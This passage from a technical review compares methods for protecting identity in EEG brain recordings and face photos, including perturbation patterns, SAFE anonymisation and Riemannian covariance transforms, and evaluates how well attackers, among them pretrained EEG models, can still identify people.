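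The original paper is consistent with both training-only protection and protection of every recording. Meng and colleagues state that they trained on one session and tested on the rest, but not whether they perturbed the test sessions. In an illustration, they compare a classifier trained on clean data with one trained on perturbed data and credit the protection to the "perturbed identity-unlearnable training EEG data". This suggests that both classifiers were tested on the same clean session. However, in their motivating example, a company perturbs all of a volunteer's sessions so that nobody can link them.

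The test data were either clean or contained newly computed patterns. If the test session had contained the same personal patterns as the training session, accuracy would have been close to 100%, as it was with the reused square waves.

In Muhaimin and Nagarajan's reproduction, EEGNet's accuracy fell from 68.7% to 8.5%, which suggests strong protection. Given how they describe the method, they probably tested the model on clean data. However, their appendix reports accuracy "on unperturbed and on user-wise perturbed data", so it is again unclear whether the test session was perturbed.

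Even if all three studies tested on clean data, they differ in other ways that could explain the gap:

- **How the attacker trains.** Meng and colleagues trained the user classifier on features learned for the task. Chen and colleagues trained the whole network to identify people. Muhaimin and Nagarajan appear to have used task features in their reproduction, because their unprotected EEGNet reached 68.7%, close to the original 67.12%. When they trained EEGNet directly for identification elsewhere in the paper, it reached 94.4% on the same nine people.
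- **What the classifier receives.** For the nine-person dataset, Meng and colleagues cut two-second trials, kept frequencies from 4 to 40 Hz and stored 128 values per second. Chen and colleagues used four-second trials, 8 to 32 Hz and 250 values per second. Longer trials give a classifier more identity information to find.
- **How well the settings carry over.** Chen and colleagues kept the original settings for the perturbation, which Meng and colleagues had chosen for the shorter trials. The same penalty on a pattern's size can produce a relatively weaker pattern when the recordings have a different length or scale.
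- **The implementation.** Muhaimin and Nagarajan found much stronger protection against DeepCNN than the original study did (15.6% against 48.60%). Their task accuracy for that network was also lower, at 47.2% compared with 53.6%, so their patterns may have been more disruptive or their network less well trained.

A later experiment suggests that direct training alone is not the explanation. In *Protecting Multiple Types of Privacy Simultaneously in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), Meng, Jiang and colleagues trained networks directly on recordings of 54 people to predict identity, gender and whether the person had used a brain-computer interface before. They computed one pattern for each person, one for each gender and one for each level of experience, then added the three relevant patterns to every trial.

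EEGNet's identification accuracy fell from 25.55% to 4.52%, and ShallowCNN's from 49.13% to 9.76%, where chance is 1.85%. Accuracy at predicting gender and experience fell to within about one percentage point of chance. Average task accuracy fell only from 82.45% to 82.15%, even though this version has no term to keep task outputs stable. That fits the argument that a task model is unlikely to learn a pattern that doesn't predict the task label.

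So these patterns can defeat a network trained directly for identification. But the follow-up, like the original, doesn't specify whether the held-out session was clean. Its attackers were also weak even without protection. Muhaimin and Nagarajan used EEGNet to identify people in the same 54-person dataset 79.1% of the time, three times the follow-up's accuracy without protection. One likely reason is that Meng and colleagues rescaled each person's recordings separately for every task and session, which removes differences in signal strength. They also mixed trials from three different tasks.

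The re-test deserves the most weight if a model trained on the protected data will be used to identify people in clean recordings. It is the only one of these experiments that explicitly leaves the test data clean, and it uses the stronger kind of attacker. However, the researchers who ran it were proposing a competing method, and they tested only user-wise patterns, so sample-wise patterns remain untested under those conditions.

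Researchers could settle the dispute directly by training one classifier on a perturbed session and testing it on both a clean and a perturbed copy of the next session. They could build on existing code, since Chen and colleagues have a public repository and Muhaimin and Nagarajan plan to release theirs.

### One method in all four combinations

In *Task-Preserving EEG Anonymization Using Latent Feature Masking*, Mehlman and Narayanan show that protecting both the training and test data can be less safe than protecting only the training data. They tested one anonymisation method, SAFE, in all four combinations of clean and protected data.

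SAFE re-synthesises each recording instead of adding a pattern. An encoder compresses a trial into a list of features, another network suppresses some of them, partly at random, and a decoder rebuilds the signal. During training, one classifier predicts the task from the rebuilt signal and another predicts the person. SAFE is trained to make the task easier to predict and the person harder to identify, while keeping the signal close to the original.

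The table gives accuracy in percent for the nine-person movement dataset and for 105 people opening and closing their hands.

| Training data | Test data | Identity, 9 people | Task, 9 people | Identity, 105 people | Task, 105 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 99.1 | 49.4 | 95.6 | 82.8 |
| Clean | Protected | 18.6 | 39.5 | 1.7 | 75.3 |
| Protected | Clean | 16.1 | 30.9 | 1.7 | 71.1 |
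| Protected | Protected | 68.6 | 46.7 | 12.2 | 81.0 |
| Chance level | | 11.1 | 25.0 | 1.0 | 50.0 |

With training-only protection, the attacker identified the nine people 16.1% of the time. When SAFE processed the test data as well, the attacker's accuracy rose to 68.6%. In another dataset, with 52 people, it rose from 3.3% to 64.5%.

The protected recordings therefore still contain plenty of identity information that a classifier can learn, but what it learns doesn't carry over to clean recordings because SAFE has changed the form of the signal. The task results show the same mismatch. On the nine-person dataset, a task model trained on protected data scored 46.7% on protected data but 30.9% on clean data, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Much of the apparent privacy in the training-only case comes from a change that also ruins the data for its intended use.

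An attacker may be able to remove this mismatch. Mehlman and Narayanan consider an owner who offers SAFE as an online service so that legitimate users can process their own recordings and recover the lost task accuracy. An attacker could use the same service to process clean recordings of unknown people, then identify them with a classifier trained on the protected release. This raises the attacker's success rate from 16.1% to 68.6%. A secret user-wise pattern doesn't have this particular weakness, because choosing the right pattern for a recording requires already knowing who is in it.

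The 68.6% figure may overstate how well an attacker could link recordings from different days. Mehlman and Narayanan used only one session per person in the nine-person dataset and tested identification on held-out trials from that session, so a classifier can rely partly on that day's conditions, such as how the electrodes were placed. They themselves suggest that differences in recording conditions may have made people in this dataset and the 52-person one easier to identify.

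### Altering every released session

Muhaimin and Nagarajan designed their method to protect both the training and test data, and they tested it across sessions. In their scenario, the attacker receives one protected session labeled with names, trains a classifier on it from scratch, and tries to identify people in another protected session.

The method changes a trial's *covariance matrix*. If *X* is a trial with one row per electrode and *t* moments in time, the matrix is

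*C* = *X X*ᵀ / *t*

The diagonal of the covariance matrix shows how strong the signal is at each electrode, and the other entries show how strongly each pair of electrodes varies together. Many movement decoders rely on this matrix, but it also differs between people.

After filtering the signal to 8–30 Hz, the range of the main movement rhythms, the owner aligns each person's average covariance with the average for the whole group. Let *C̄ᵤ* be the average for person *u*, *C̄* the average for everyone, and *L*(*A*) a matrix square root, meaning a lower-triangular matrix with *L*(*A*) *L*(*A*)ᵀ = *A*. The map

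*Wᵤ* = *L*(*C̄*) *L*(*C̄ᵤ*)⁻¹

moves the personal average exactly onto the group average, because *Wᵤ C̄ᵤ Wᵤ*ᵀ = *C̄*. The averages are *Riemannian means*, which respect the curved geometry of covariance matrices. For single positive numbers, a Riemannian mean is the geometric mean.

With one electrode, the covariance is the variance of the signal. Suppose Ana's average variance is 4 and Ben's is 1, so the group average is √(4 × 1) = 2. The owner multiplies Ana's signal by √(2/4), about 0.71, and Ben's by √(2/1), about 1.41, which gives both an average variance of 2.

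Ana's trials might still vary more from one to the next than Ben's do. The owner therefore writes each trial's covariance as a vector of logarithmic deviations from the group average and equalises the *scatter*, or spread, of those vectors:

*Aᵤ* = *S*^(1/2) *Sᵤ*^(−1/2)

Here *Sᵤ* is the covariance of person *u*'s vectors and *S* is the covariance of everyone's. If Ana's deviations have a standard deviation of 0.6 and Ben's 0.2, the pooled value is about 0.45, so the owner multiplies Ana's deviations by 0.75 and Ben's by 2.2. With 22 electrodes, this step also makes everyone's trials tend to vary in the same directions. Finally, the owner adjusts the signal itself so that it has the new covariance.

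The owner can apply each step at partial strength. Muhaimin and Nagarajan used 90% of the mean alignment on both datasets, but only 35% of the scatter equalisation on the nine-person dataset and 60% on the 54-person one. They chose these strengths and computed all the maps using only the first session. Two further adjustments within narrower frequency ranges made a difference of less than one percentage point.

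### Results against covariance attackers

Muhaimin and Nagarajan trained five covariance-based identity classifiers and reported the most accurate one in each condition. They compared their method with two standard ways of making recordings from different people more alike. *Euclidean alignment* normalises each person's average covariance, and the other baseline also rescales the overall spread by a single number per person. Developers already use such steps to help decoders work on new people, though neither is a privacy method.

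They also tried *differential privacy*, which adds enough random noise to limit how much any one item can affect what is released. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a fixed movement decoder for each dataset.

| Processing of both sessions | Best attacker, 9 people | Movement, 9 people | Best attacker, 54 people | Movement, 54 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–30 Hz filter only | 90.8 | 71.9 | 90.8 | 65.3 |
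| Euclidean alignment | 69.0 | 74.8 | 48.4 | 65.8 |
| Recentring and rescaling | 46.3 | 69.8 | 54.5 | 63.6 |
| Differential privacy | 21.7–34.2 | 31.4–35.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Riemannian transform | 15.6 | 64.9 | 9.9 | 63.1 |
| Chance level | 11.1 | 25.0 | 1.9 | 50.0 |

Euclidean alignment improves movement decoding and lowers identification, but the best attacker still identifies the person in about half to two thirds of trials. The Riemannian transform lowers identification much further, although the identification rate of 9.9% on the 54-person dataset is still more than five times chance. Pooling a session's trials did not help attackers who used covariance.

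Both main steps, mean alignment and scatter equalisation, are necessary. With mean alignment alone, the best attacker reached 29.5% identification accuracy on the nine-person dataset and 59.0% on the 54-person dataset. With scatter equalisation alone, the best attacker reached about 84% on both. Removing mean alignment from the full method also lowered accuracy on the movement task by 13.7 percentage points on the nine-person dataset.

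On the second session, however, the transform works somewhat differently from the example with Ana and Ben. In the nine-person dataset, the distance between different people's averages hardly changed, from 13.0 to 12.4, but the spread of each person's trials rose from 8.0 to 14.7, so the groups overlapped.

Muhaimin and Nagarajan report losses in task accuracy that look moderate, 7.0 percentage points for nine people and about 2 for 54, but they measure them against data already filtered to 8–30 Hz. Because the filter is part of their release, an owner choosing between releasing the original data and the protected data should count the whole loss from the unfiltered recordings. On the nine-person dataset, that loss was 8.7 points for the same decoder. A deeper network lost 17.8 points, falling from 70.1% to 52.3%.

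Adding noise for differential privacy destroyed most of the task information. At the strictest setting, one version of the noise had a scale of 44, nearly a thousand times the typical covariance entry of around 1/22. The formal guarantee covers only the replacement of one trial, but each person contributed 288 trials per session, so protecting a person's entire contribution in the same way would require even more noise. These results rule out one simple way of adding noise to every trial, but not every possible use of differential privacy.

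### Identity outside the covariance matrix

The Riemannian transform gives much weaker protection against classifiers that process the recording in other ways. With protection, the accuracy of EEGNet, trained directly to identify people, fell from 94.4% to 83.3% on the nine-person dataset and from 79.1% to 38.1% on the 54-person dataset, where 38.1% is about twenty times chance level. A simpler classifier that used only the signal power at each electrode still reached 72.7% and 33.6% on the same two datasets. An attacker could try EEGNet without knowing anything about the defence, since it is a standard network for this kind of data.

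Muhaimin and Nagarajan see their transform and the perturbation of Meng and colleagues as complementary because the transform protects against covariance attackers, while the perturbation reduces EEGNet's accuracy to 8.5% but does not affect covariance attackers. The EEGNet results are not directly comparable, since the 83.3% comes from a network that identified 94.4% of unprotected trials and the 8.5% from one that identified only 68.7%. When Chen and colleagues re-tested the perturbation on the same nine people, it also failed against two of the three networks. Combining the two methods might therefore protect less than these figures suggest, and Muhaimin and Nagarajan leave the combination as an open question.

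### What two-sided protection asks of the data's controller

Whoever controls the later recordings has to process all of them before an attacker gets a copy. With the Riemannian transform, they also have to know who each recording came from, because *Wᵤ* and *Aᵤ* differ for each person. A hospital can look this up in its records, but someone handling a recording from an unknown person can't choose the right maps.

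The controller also needs an earlier session from each person to compute the maps, which it must store for later use and keep secret. The experiments assume that the attacker never sees the maps, and someone who obtained *Wᵤ* could reverse the mean alignment. Muhaimin and Nagarajan leave attackers who know more about the transform to future work.

Several organisations would have to coordinate, because two hospitals that each computed a group average from their own patients would move the same person's recordings towards two different targets. No experiment here measured whether an attacker could still link the results. Even within one organisation, linking two later sessions with each other remains untested, because one of the two sessions in every test was used to compute the maps.

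When every recording is protected, people who use the data for its intended purpose also have to transform new recordings before decoding them. Muhaimin and Nagarajan trained and tested their movement decoders on protected recordings, so their task results apply to users who can do this. The results for SAFE show how much can go wrong without that step. Training-only protection has an advantage here because, in the re-test by Chen and colleagues, task models trained on perturbed data worked about as well on clean recordings as models trained on clean data.

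A hospital network that stores every seizure recording centrally could meet these conditions, but a laboratory that publishes a movement dataset usually can't. The relevant test for the laboratory is to train a classifier on protected data and apply it to clean data. Muhaimin and Nagarajan did not run this test for their method.

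## Experiments on brain recordings with unperturbed test data

Chen and colleagues tested four user-wise perturbation patterns on six EEG datasets. They perturbed only the training recordings, trained identity classifiers and task models on them, and tested both on unperturbed recordings. Identification accuracy fell from an average of more than 75% to nearly chance level, and the task models worked almost as well as without the perturbations. This is the most direct evidence that perturbing only the training data can prevent identification from EEG. But it comes from a single study, and some fairly simple attacks recovered part of the identity information.

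### Four kinds of personal pattern

The owner adds a fixed pattern Δᵤ to each trial *X* from person *u* and releases *X* + Δᵤ. The pattern has one value for each electrode and time point, and its amplitude *α* is a multiple of the standard deviation of the recordings.

The simplest pattern is random noise:

Δᵤ = *α* · U(−1, 1)

For each person, the owner draws one random number between −1 and 1 for every electrode and time point, and uses the same numbers in all of that person's trials. Because the noise repeats, it is a clue to the person's identity, which it wouldn't be if the owner drew new noise for each trial.

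The second pattern is a square wave that encodes a number. Suppose the owner draws 914 for Ana. In ten binary digits, 914 is 1110010010. The owner replaces each 0 with −1 and repeats each digit ten times, which gives 30 values of 1, then 20 of −1, 10 of 1, 20 of −1, 10 of 1 and 10 of −1. At 250 values per second this wave lasts 0.4 seconds, so it repeats ten times in a four-second trial. Every electrode *j* receives the same wave *wᵤ* at a different strength:

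Δᵤ(*j*, *t*) = *α* · *aⱼ* · *wᵤ*(*t*), with each *aⱼ* drawn at random between 0.5 and 1.5

Ana therefore has one code in time and another across her scalp. Neither random noise nor the square wave needs a surrogate model.

The third pattern uses the error-minimising objective with one addition:

min over Δᵤ of *L*( *D*( shuffle(*Xᵢ* + Δᵤ) ), *u* )

*D* is a surrogate identity classifier, and "shuffle" cuts the trial into segments and joins them in random order. The pattern must reveal the person even after shuffling, so an attacker can't defeat it just by rearranging the recording.

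The fourth is error-maximising noise, which the owner computes against three surrogates trained on clean data:

max over Δᵤ of Σₘ *L*( *Dₘ*(*Xᵢ* + Δᵤ), *u* ), for *m* = 1, 2, 3

A pattern that misleads all three models is less likely to depend on a quirk of one of them, although all three are EEGNets. For both optimised patterns, the owner sets Δᵤ = *α* · tanh(Λᵤ) and adjusts Λᵤ. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pattern's values stay between −*α* and *α*.

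For three of the four movement datasets, the amplitude *α* was 0.5 standard deviations for random noise and the square wave and 0.3 for the optimised patterns. For the dataset of 16 people who saw feedback on a computer's choices, it was 1.0 for random noise and the square wave and 0.5 for the optimised patterns. For the remaining two datasets, it was 1.0 for all perturbations.

Those last two patterns are not faint. The correlations of 0.88 to 0.96 between original and perturbed trials come from the nine-person dataset, which has the smallest amplitudes. If a pattern is unrelated to the brain signal, the correlation should be about 1/√(1 + *r*²), where *r* is the pattern's typical size in standard deviations. For the square wave with *α* = 0.5, *r* is about 0.52 and the formula gives 0.89, close to the measured 0.88. With *α* = 1.0, the formula gives 0.69 because the added wave is about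 as strong as the recording.

### Results on clean recordings

Chen and colleagues trained on the first session or sessions of each dataset and tested on the rest. The datasets of 60 and 109 people contain only one session each, so they split those recordings by blocks. They repeated every experiment five times and averaged the results. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of each person's accuracy, which gives everyone equal weight.

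The table shows identification accuracy in percent, averaged over EEGNet, DeepCNN and ShallowCNN.

| People and task | Chance level | No protection | Random noise | Square wave | Error-minimising | Error-maximising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, four imagined movements | 11.1 | 93.2 | 11.3 | 12.2 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| 9, left or right hand (3 electrodes) | 11.1 | 77.1 | 12.7 | 11.6 | 11.4 | 9.9 |
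| 60, left or right hand | 1.7 | 81.1 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 109, left or right hand | 0.9 | 71.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 16, good or bad feedback | 6.3 | 50.9 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 10, target or other image | 10.0 | 93.2 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 10.5 | 10.9 |

The averages that Chen and colleagues print don't match their detailed results, which show somewhat better protection. The printed averages are 76.35% without protection, 12.58% with random noise, 11.13% with the square wave, 9.14% with error-minimising noise and 10.96% with error-maximising noise. The detailed results for the 18 combinations of dataset and network average 77.81% without protection and 8.23%, 8.10%, 7.21% and 7.37% with the four patterns, in the same order. The average chance level is 6.84%.

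Task accuracy fell by about 1.3 percentage points on average. The largest loss was 3.5 points, for EEGNet on the 60-person dataset with error-minimising noise. In one case accuracy rose by 3.7 points, perhaps because the noise made the network rely less on details of the training data.

Optimising the patterns made surprisingly little difference. On average, random noise came within about one percentage point of the best optimised pattern. This fits the theory that a pattern works by reliably predicting the person. The pattern's size probably matters too, since the much smaller patterns from the earlier method mostly failed on unperturbed data.

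With random noise, ShallowCNN identified the 109 people 6.91% of the time, which is only about 6 percentage points above chance but 7.5 times the chance level. ShallowCNN had the highest accuracy after protection on all six datasets. A mismatch between the EEGNet surrogates and a different attacking network can't fully explain this, because random noise and the square wave use no surrogate. ShallowCNN resembles older methods that classify movements by signal strength, and a repeated pattern may be a less useful shortcut for such a network.

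### Attempts to remove the pattern

An attacker who suspects a hidden pattern would probably process the data before or during training. Chen and colleagues tried adversarial training and three ways of processing the recordings:

- A surface Laplacian, a common EEG processing step, compares each electrode with its neighbours to bring out local activity.
- A time shift moves each trial left or right by a random amount.
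- Segment shuffling cuts each trial into pieces and joins them in random order.

Random noise was the least robust pattern. Time shifts and shuffling clearly weakened its protection, especially on the datasets of 60 and 109 people. Identification accuracy rose as adversarial training became stronger, but then fell because very strong adversarial training also harms the classifier.

The other three patterns worked better, but they also failed to fully prevent identification. The table gives the highest identification accuracy, in percent, that any of the three networks reached on clean data.

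| People (chance level) | Pattern | Adversarial training | Surface Laplacian | Time shift | Shuffled segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (11.1) | Square wave | 11.85 | 12.57 | 15.29 | 17.79 |
| 9 (11.1) | Error-minimising | 11.94 | 12.01 | 30.56 | 23.54 |
| 9 (11.1) | Error-maximising | 19.78 | 13.36 | 24.06 | 20.93 |
| 109 (0.9) | Square wave | 9.52 | 2.51 | 14.16 | 15.44 |
| 109 (0.9) | Error-minimising | 11.89 | 1.35 | 16.62 | 15.71 |
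| 109 (0.9) | Error-maximising | 19.26 | 2.00 | 13.69 | 14.14 |
| 10 (10.0) | Square wave | 22.57 | 12.93 | 19.20 | 20.04 |
| 10 (10.0) | Error-minimising | 13.54 | 10.28 | 13.03 | 11.69 |
| 10 (10.0) | Error-maximising | 11.31 | 10.05 | 13.09 | 14.10 |

Chen and colleagues describe these three patterns as robust because identification "remained low". That is fair compared with unprotected data, but identification was still well above chance. With error-minimising noise, an attacker who only shifted the trials in time identified the nine people 30.56% of the time, nearly three times chance. On the 109-person dataset, adversarial training reached 19.26% against error-maximising noise, 21 times chance.

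No pattern was best on every dataset, so an owner can't choose one from the averages alone. Error-minimising noise had the worst result on the nine-person dataset but worked well on the ten-person dataset, where the square wave protected identities least. Chen and colleagues recommend testing several patterns and amplitudes on a dataset before releasing it.

### Which design choices matter

The patterns would have leaked far more without three features of their design. Chen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and repeated the attacks. The table shows the results for ShallowCNN as percentages.

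| Pattern and feature | Attack | People | Without the feature | With the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square wave: different strength at each electrode | Surface Laplacian | 9 | 67.66 | 12.57 |
| Square wave: different strength at each electrode | Shuffled segments | 109 | 67.95 | 9.61 |
| Error-minimising: shuffling in the objective | Time shift | 9 | 66.70 | 30.56 |
| Error-minimising: shuffling in the objective | Time shift | 109 | 51.44 | 16.15 |
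| Error-maximising: three surrogates | Shuffled segments | 109 | 31.64 | 14.14 |
| Error-maximising: three surrogates | Time shift | 9 | 26.39 | 24.06 |

The square wave needs different strengths at different electrodes. If every electrode receives the same wave, a surface Laplacian removes it by subtracting one copy from another. The brain signal remains because it differs between neighbouring electrodes.

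The different strengths at the electrodes also help against time shifts. If Ana's wave moves by one digit, 1110010010 becomes 1100100101, which is the code for 805. If Ben has that number, a network can no longer tell their waves apart by shape alone and may learn to use their brain signals instead. Ten binary digits allow 1,024 codes, but only 108 remain distinct if the wave can start at any digit, which is too few for 109 people. The strengths don't change when the recording moves in time, so they still identify the person.

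Shuffling in the error-minimising objective has a similar purpose. Without it, the optimiser can rely on a feature at one exact moment, and a time shift makes that feature unreliable. Even with shuffling, the attack reached 30.56% on nine people, so the pattern was only partly independent of timing. Using three surrogates helped considerably on the 109-person dataset but hardly at all against time shifts on the nine-person dataset.

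These features defend against one kind of processing but can make another attack more effective. Varying the electrode strengths raised ShallowCNN's accuracy after adversarial training from 13.72% to 22.57% on the ten-person dataset, and shuffling in the objective raised it from 7.91% to 11.89% on the 109-person dataset.

The tests also favoured the defence somewhat, because they applied the same kind of shuffling that the owner had used to design the error-minimising pattern. An attacker can choose a transformation the owner didn't anticipate.

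### Classifiers without neural networks

The shortcut explanation comes mainly from research on neural networks, so older methods are a useful check. Chen and colleagues summarised each trial using wavelets, the short-time Fourier transform and an autoregressive model. The first two describe which frequencies are present and when, and the third describes how well earlier values predict the next one. The team then trained two classifiers on each summary: XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which draws straight boundaries between people.

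The protection doesn't depend on anything specific to deep learning, because it also worked against XGBoost and LDA. Without it, XGBoost identified people 59.12% of the time on average and LDA 72.95%. The four patterns reduced these averages to 7.58–9.04% for XGBoost and 7.30–8.32% for LDA. For LDA with autoregressive features on the nine-person dataset, accuracy fell from 96.88% to about 11% with every pattern.

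The perturbations failed most clearly when classifiers used short-time Fourier transform features on the 109-person dataset. With random noise in the training data, LDA still identified people 25.09% of the time, 27 times chance level, and XGBoost did so 23.21% of the time. LDA's accuracy was 9.95% with error-maximising noise, 8.24% with error-minimising noise and 2.70% with the square wave. Random noise may be a weak clue for a classifier that uses frequency features because its power is spread fairly evenly over all frequencies for everyone, whereas a square wave concentrates its power at frequencies that depend on the person's number.

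On the nine-person dataset, 19 of the 24 accuracies after protection are exactly 11.11%, or one in nine. Random guesses would give accuracies scattered around that value, so the exact matches suggest that the classifier named the same person for every clean trial, probably because clean trials fell far outside the range of the perturbed training data. The attack failed in these experiments, but an attacker who saw the same name for every recording would know that something was wrong. They could then try to rescale the clean data to match the training data, which the experiments don't test.

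### A better-equipped attacker

The attackers in these experiments train from scratch on only protected data. They have no clean recordings labeled with names, although even a small share of clean data can weaken a shortcut considerably. They also don't try to estimate the pattern, which is a serious omission because a fixed pattern is easy to remove.

The released dataset shows which trials belong to the same person. An attacker can take two of Ana's trials and subtract one from the other:

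(*Xᵢ* + Δᵤ) − (*Xⱼ* + Δᵤ) = *Xᵢ* − *Xⱼ*

Subtracting one training trial from another that contains the same pattern cancels the pattern exactly, whatever its shape or size, so the attacker doesn't need to know the pattern. This works against all four patterns, as long as the trials keep their original timing. The attacker can train a classifier on these differences and then apply it to differences between clean trials from an unknown person.

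Subtraction also removes any brain response that is identical in every trial, but much of the identity information should survive. If the activity in two trials is independent, the covariance matrix of their difference is the sum of the two trials' covariance matrices, so it still shows how strongly the signals at Ana's electrodes vary together. On unprotected data, Muhaimin and Nagarajan identified people from covariance matrices about 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues did not test subtraction, so its success rate is unknown. An owner could counter subtraction by switching between several patterns for each person, but would then need new evidence that the protection works.

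Covariance classifiers might identify people even without subtraction. When Muhaimin and Nagarajan reproduced the earlier user-wise method, the results of their five covariance attackers changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points. The larger patterns here could protect better, but probably not all equally well. The square wave adds about *α*²·*aⱼ*·*aₖ* to the covariance between electrodes *j* and *k*, which gives each person a distinctive mark. Random noise adds about *α*²/3 to each electrode's own variance and almost nothing between electrodes, and it does so for everyone. It therefore gives these classifiers hardly any person-specific shortcut to learn, although the mismatch with clean data might still cause errors.

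The experiments also score each trial separately, while someone with a whole session could pool its trials. This matters most where protection was incomplete, but average accuracy doesn't show how much pooling would help. If a classifier is right in 30.56% of each person's trials and its errors are spread evenly over the other eight people, its most frequent answer over 50 independent trials would nearly always be correct. If it always recognises three of the nine people and never the others, its average accuracy would be similar, but pooling would gain nothing.

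Finally, the two largest datasets come from single sessions, and the datasets with several sessions have at most 16 people. So the experiments don't show how well the patterns protect a large group when the clean recordings come from another day.

### Pretrained EEG models as attackers

All three neural networks in the study are convolutional. Fuhrmeister and colleagues criticise earlier EEG protections for relying heavily on convolutional networks and for not examining how much identity information remains. They cite a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, that identified 109 people with more than 95% accuracy. Training a transformer on the perturbed data would be a simple extension of the existing tests.

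Pretrained models are harder to defend against. EEG foundation models learn general features from large collections of recordings before anyone applies them to a particular dataset. An attacker can keep such a model frozen, with its weights unchanged, and use it to turn recordings into feature vectors. The attacker then averages the vectors of each known person's trials and assigns a new recording to the nearest average. Because the protected data never train the feature extractor, the pattern can help only by moving the protected vectors far enough from the clean ones to cause wrong matches.

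This attack can work very well on clean data. Tai (2026) applied it in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* to 20 people from the same public collection as the 109-person dataset. The nearest average belonged to the right person 95.0% of the time with the model BIOT, 76.0% with LaBraM and 47.3% with EEGPT, compared with 5% by chance.

These figures come from training and test windows within the same short recording, so they partly reflect that day's conditions. In one test with BIOT, leaving a gap between training and test windows lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 81.6%. The results also depend on the data. On two-channel sleep recordings of 13 people, Tai found only 20.0% accuracy with LaBraM, compared with 7.7% by chance.

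Identity can persist in learned features across sessions, too. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) describes a model trained for a public task on recordings of 15 people. A linear classifier using the model's features identified people in a held-out session 48.05% of the time, against a chance level of 6.67%. Unlike the 20-person test, this one involved a change of session, though the model was not a foundation model.

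It is hard to predict whether protective patterns would confuse a frozen model. Lin and colleagues traced part of the identity information in LaBraM and another model, CBraMod, to the smooth decline in signal power from low to high frequencies. Removing this decline lowered identification from the models' features by 9 to 19 percentage points. Random noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it would flatten the decline in protected recordings and might make them hard to match with clean ones. But an attacker could first filter out or subtract the noise.

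Models built to recognise people pose a more direct threat. *NeuroShield* (Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe, 2026) trained an open-source model on 28,116 sessions from 15,762 people. The model accepts different numbers of electrodes and lengths of recording, and it can enrol a new person by storing a feature vector, without retraining. It is intended for authentication (checking that users are who they claim to be), but the same comparison of feature vectors can link recordings that people didn't intend to link.

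Fallahi and colleagues tested the model on two datasets that it had not seen in pretraining. After further training, its equal error rate was 0.44 to 8.06 percentage points lower than that of the best earlier method. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. An attacker could also train the model further, but if they used protected data, the model might learn the added patterns. An attacker with clean recordings of other people could avoid this by training on those instead.

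No published study appears to have tested the four patterns against any of these models or replicated the original results. Muhaimin and Nagarajan cite the four patterns in their October 2026 paper but reproduce only the older method. A first test would need little new work. It would use a frozen model to compute each person's average feature vector from the perturbed training trials, then try to match clean trials from a later session to those vectors, with and without subtracting pairs of trials.

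## Experiments on faces and voices with recognisers trained from scratch

Researchers have tested training-only protection on faces since 2021, longer than on brain recordings. The design is usually the same as in the EEG experiments. An attacker trains a new network on perturbed photos, then tries to recognise the same people in clean ones. But attackers usually crop and resize photos before training, and a study from July 2026 found that this can remove nearly all of the protection.

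### The first face experiments

Huang and colleagues modelled their experiment with 50 protected people on a user who posts photos online and later walks past a camera. Because such a user has few photos of other people, the researchers computed the error-minimising perturbations with a fairly small network, ResNet-18, and photos of only 100 people from a separate dataset. The attacker trained a different network, Inception-ResNet, on photos of all 10,575 people, so the perturbations had to work on a network that wasn't used to compute them and among many more people.

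The resulting accuracy is 16% on protected people and 86% on everyone else, but 16% is still about 1,700 times the chance level of 1 in 10,575. That may not reassure someone worried about being identified by a shop camera, which records many frames of each visitor.

Fowl and colleagues repeated the experiment with targeted error-maximising perturbations of the same maximum size and cut accuracy on protected people to 8%. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because they computed the perturbations with a model already trained on WebFace, the dataset that the protected people came from. An ordinary user has no such model, but a social media company might, and Fowl and colleagues had companies in mind. Some of the errors could also be consistent mix-ups, like those in the example with Ana and Ben, which an attacker could learn to reverse.

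### Conflicting results on adversarial training

Much of the later work tried to make the perturbations harder to remove. In *Stable Unlearnable Example*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) computed perturbations that keep working when random noise is present, and tested them on ten people with 102 training photos each. A network trained on clean photos recognised these people 68.89% of the time, and one trained on protected photos 10.56% of the time, where chance is 10%. Adversarial training on the protected photos raised accuracy only to 11.11%.

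Even the original error-minimising noise protected fairly well in this test, at 19.72% after the strongest adversarial training. But *Segue* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 69.5% in a very similar test on ten people from WebFace. The noise gave no protection there, since a network trained in the same way on clean photos scored 65.5%. Results for robust error-minimising noise, a variant designed to survive adversarial training, were equally contradictory, with 11.48% in one study and 63% in the other.

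The reason for the gap isn't obvious, because both teams used ResNet-18 and a perturbation limit of 8/255 by default. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe photos with the original noise as noticeably darker, which may mean that their perturbations were stronger in practice. Each test set had only about 200 photos, but a gap of 50 percentage points is far too large to be sampling error. Anyone who relies on one of these results should repeat the test on their own photos.

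### A generator that needs labels

Segue replaces the slow optimisation with a generator, a network that takes a photo and a number identifying the person and produces a perturbation. Once trained, the generator can protect a ten-person dataset in 2.2 seconds, compared with about 35 minutes for the error-minimising method.

Segue also worked against a network on which the older methods failed. All the perturbations came from a ResNet-18 surrogate. When the attacker used Inception-V3, error-minimising noise left accuracy at 73%, while Segue's perturbations reduced it to 10.5%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that Inception-V3 removes the older patterns because it processes each photo with filters of several sizes. Huang and colleagues had tested their noise against a network from the same family as Inception-V3, so success against one network is weak evidence of success even against its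 close relatives.

In the 2025 conference version of *Segue*, the researchers trained the generator on 500 people from WebFace. An attacker then recognised those people 0.23% of the time, almost exactly chance. On 500 people from another dataset, accuracy was 3.73%, far below the 80.60% without protection but about 19 times chance.

The generator's pattern depends on the number it receives. The number can be arbitrary, but it should be the same for all of Ana's photos and different for Ben's, or the pattern won't predict who is in the photo. If nobody has labelled the photos, Segue groups them by facial similarity, using a face model trained on other people, and treats each group as one person. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report that this works as long as the grouping is more than 80% accurate, although true labels work much better.

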